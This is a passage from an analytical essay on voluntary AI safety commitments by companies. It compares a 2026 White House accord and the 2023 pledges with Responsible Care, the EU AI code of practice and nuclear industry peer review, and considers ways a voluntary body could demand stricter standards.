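| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
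| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Tried to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The timetable sets no deadline for an auditor to finish. A company could hire one in December, a month before its minimum standards were due, and its directors could review compliance in January without an audit to read. The White House also says only that the companies "will aim" to hold that board meeting, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the "critical areas" the controls should monitor are undefined and that a company faces no clear penalty for missing a date.

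The timetable is still an improvement, because a company without an auditor on 1 January will have publicly missed a deadline, whereas in October nobody could have called it late.

A public promise can also acquire some legal force. If a company breaks it, a regulator may accuse the company of deceiving the public, as California's attorney general has accused OpenAI of doing over its safety practices. The risk of such lawsuits gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. But Trump seems to have other enforcers in mind. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that could deal with bad actors, and Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices.

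### How companies kept their 2023 pledges

The White House secured an earlier set of voluntary commitments under President Biden. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on how well they had kept their promises.

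The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator they found enough evidence it had met. This produced 480 scores.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, or 4 of them. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on that commitment.

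These scores measure disclosure, so they probably understate what companies did. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some promises also didn't suit every signatory. Companies that mostly use other developers' models had promised to protect model weights, although they had few of their own. But a point does not show that the pledge changed what a company did, since the company may have planned to do the same work anyway.

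Earlier signatories tended to score higher, which fits the idea that a wider membership brings in less committed companies. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety group, and each scored at least 60%. However, these were mostly the largest AI developers, with more staff to do the work and write about it, so it is unclear how much of their lead reflects commitment and how much reflects resources.

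Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state precisely what counts as fulfilling them, fit each company's role, and let the public check the results. They suggest, for example, that companies publish a report six months after signing. The 2026 accord improves on the earlier pledges by adding an auditor and, belatedly, deadlines. But it leaves its main terms undefined, and the parts of the text and timetable that the White House and the press have described do not require companies to publish the auditors' findings. Outsiders may therefore be no better able to score compliance with the accord than with the earlier pledges.

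### Responsible Care and the danger of a free label

The American chemical industry's trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. In the programme's first years, the association did not require outside audits or expel companies for failing to follow the codes.

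*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of plants owned by members and non-members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, adjusting for size and industry. It found that dirtier companies were more likely to join, and that members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began.

This is worse than the model of six developers predicts, because in the model a lax body does a little good. In Responsible Care, the companies with the worst records had the most to gain from a respectable label, and they could get it without changing much. An AI body that certified every member based on the member's own safety framework would have the same problem. A careless developer would value the certificate more than would a careful developer whose customers already trusted it.

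Responsible Care may still have done some good. It may have led some non-members to clean up too, for instance by spreading better methods, and the study would miss that because it compared members with non-members. The association later required members to get outside certification, which suggests that it also saw a weakness in relying on their word.

### The EU code and the law behind it

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary too, but the duties it covers are compulsory under the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the code and follows it has a recognised way to show that it meets those duties. A developer that refuses to sign has to show this by other means and may have to answer more questions from the European Commission. The Act lets the Commission fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is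 higher, and enforcement is due to begin in August 2026.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, calls for a safety framework, risk assessments, prompt reports of serious incidents and, in many cases, outside evaluators.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code in the summer of 2025, though Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter, calling the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act required.

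Microsoft and Amazon accepted the EU's more demanding text but stayed out of the White House's milder one. Strictness alone would make the opposite more likely. But a developer that refused the EU code still had to obey the Act, so refusing spared it much less than refusing the White House accord would.

Letting companies sign individual chapters kept xAI's commitment on safety, which the EU might have lost if it had insisted on all three. This approach is useful when companies object to different things, but it also lets them pick the duties they find least burdensome and still call themselves signatories. A body could limit this by making only the safety chapter compulsory for membership and by listing which chapters each company had accepted.

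Meta's refusal to sign shows that a legal threat does not guarantee that every company will join. But the Act still covered Meta, so refusing gave it less of an advantage over companies that signed, which in the model's terms means the law reduced leakage.

### Why peer review worked in nuclear power

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that ran a commercial reactor joined. INPO teams that include engineers from other companies' plants inspect each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants and shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it.

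Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Each company therefore had a strong interest in how the others ran their reactors.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticised management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticisms to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's criticisms had much more effect once the regulator had closed the plant.

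Insurers also put pressure on operators. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and has used INPO's grades in setting premiums. Federal rules require operators to have insurance, and an operator that left INPO would have trouble keeping it, so membership is voluntary mainly in form.

Nuclear safety improved greatly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, with far fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns. But the government also tightened its own rules after the accident, so the record cannot show how much of the improvement came from INPO.

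A larger problem with the comparison is that AI developers, like oil companies, are more protective of their technology than nuclear utilities were. When INPO began, most of its members were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so an engineer could show a visitor from another utility how a plant worked without helping a rival. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar safety institute for offshore drilling, but recognised that oil companies would be less willing to share their technology. Peer reviewers for AI would have to be independent evaluators instead of a competitor's engineers, and would lack some of the practical knowledge that makes INPO's teams useful.

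### What lets a body ask for more

A legal minimum replaces a lax voluntary body and also helps a strict one. In the model, a law imposing level 4 on all six developers would score 24, more than any of the voluntary bodies. If the three willing developers also kept their own body at level 7, the total would be 33, and they would lose less to their rivals because the rivals would have to meet level 4.

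The threat of a law can have some of the same effect before the law passes, but only if companies believe the threat. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to give the White House accord legal force. Companies could reasonably doubt that it would, since Trump still opposed federal legislation.

Developers may accept stricter rules if membership gives them access to markets, and this can change which body is best. Suppose government agencies bought models only from members, and each developer therefore accepted five more levels of strictness than before. The least willing developer would now accept level 6, so a body of all six could score 36, the same as a body of the three most willing at level 12. If each developer accepted more than five extra levels, the six-member body would score higher.

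This example assumes that every developer values the market equally. A ban on government purchases would matter a lot to a company that sells to federal agencies and much less to Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising. The ban might therefore raise the tolerance of developers that were already willing. Requiring everyone who sells models in the country to join, as brokerages must join FINRA, would avoid this problem, but the body would no longer be voluntary.

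Lower insurance premiums can encourage companies to join a voluntary body if the companies need insurance and insurers can tell good risks from bad. If membership cut a developer's premium from $80 million to $50 million a year, the developer would gain by joining as long as the body's demands cost less than $30 million a year. A safe harbour offers a similar reward by lowering legal costs, but it carries dangers for victims. Frontier developers have no duty to insure like the one nuclear operators have, and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums. Congress could create such a duty, but insurers would probably rely on the body's own audits to set premiums, so those audits would have to be good first.

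Phasing in duties can let a body demand more of companies after they have joined. A company that has already hired an auditor and formed a safety team can meet the next requirement more easily, and leaving would embarrass it more than never having joined. If each developer would accept two more levels of strictness to avoid a public exit, a body that started at level 1 with all six could move to level 3 and keep them, raising its score from 6 to 18. ABC News reported that Amodei has suggested a similar progression for agreements between countries. He thinks the most feasible step is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, and limiting how fast AI systems can improve themselves would be harder still.

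A company that expects a voluntary body's demands to grow may refuse even the first ones. The body could reduce this fear by publishing its full schedule of requirements at the start and limiting how strict they could become without a new vote. In return, it could require members to give a year's notice before leaving and continue to audit them during that year. A developer could still leave to avoid a rule it disliked, but it could not do so at short notice just before releasing the model that the rule was meant to check.
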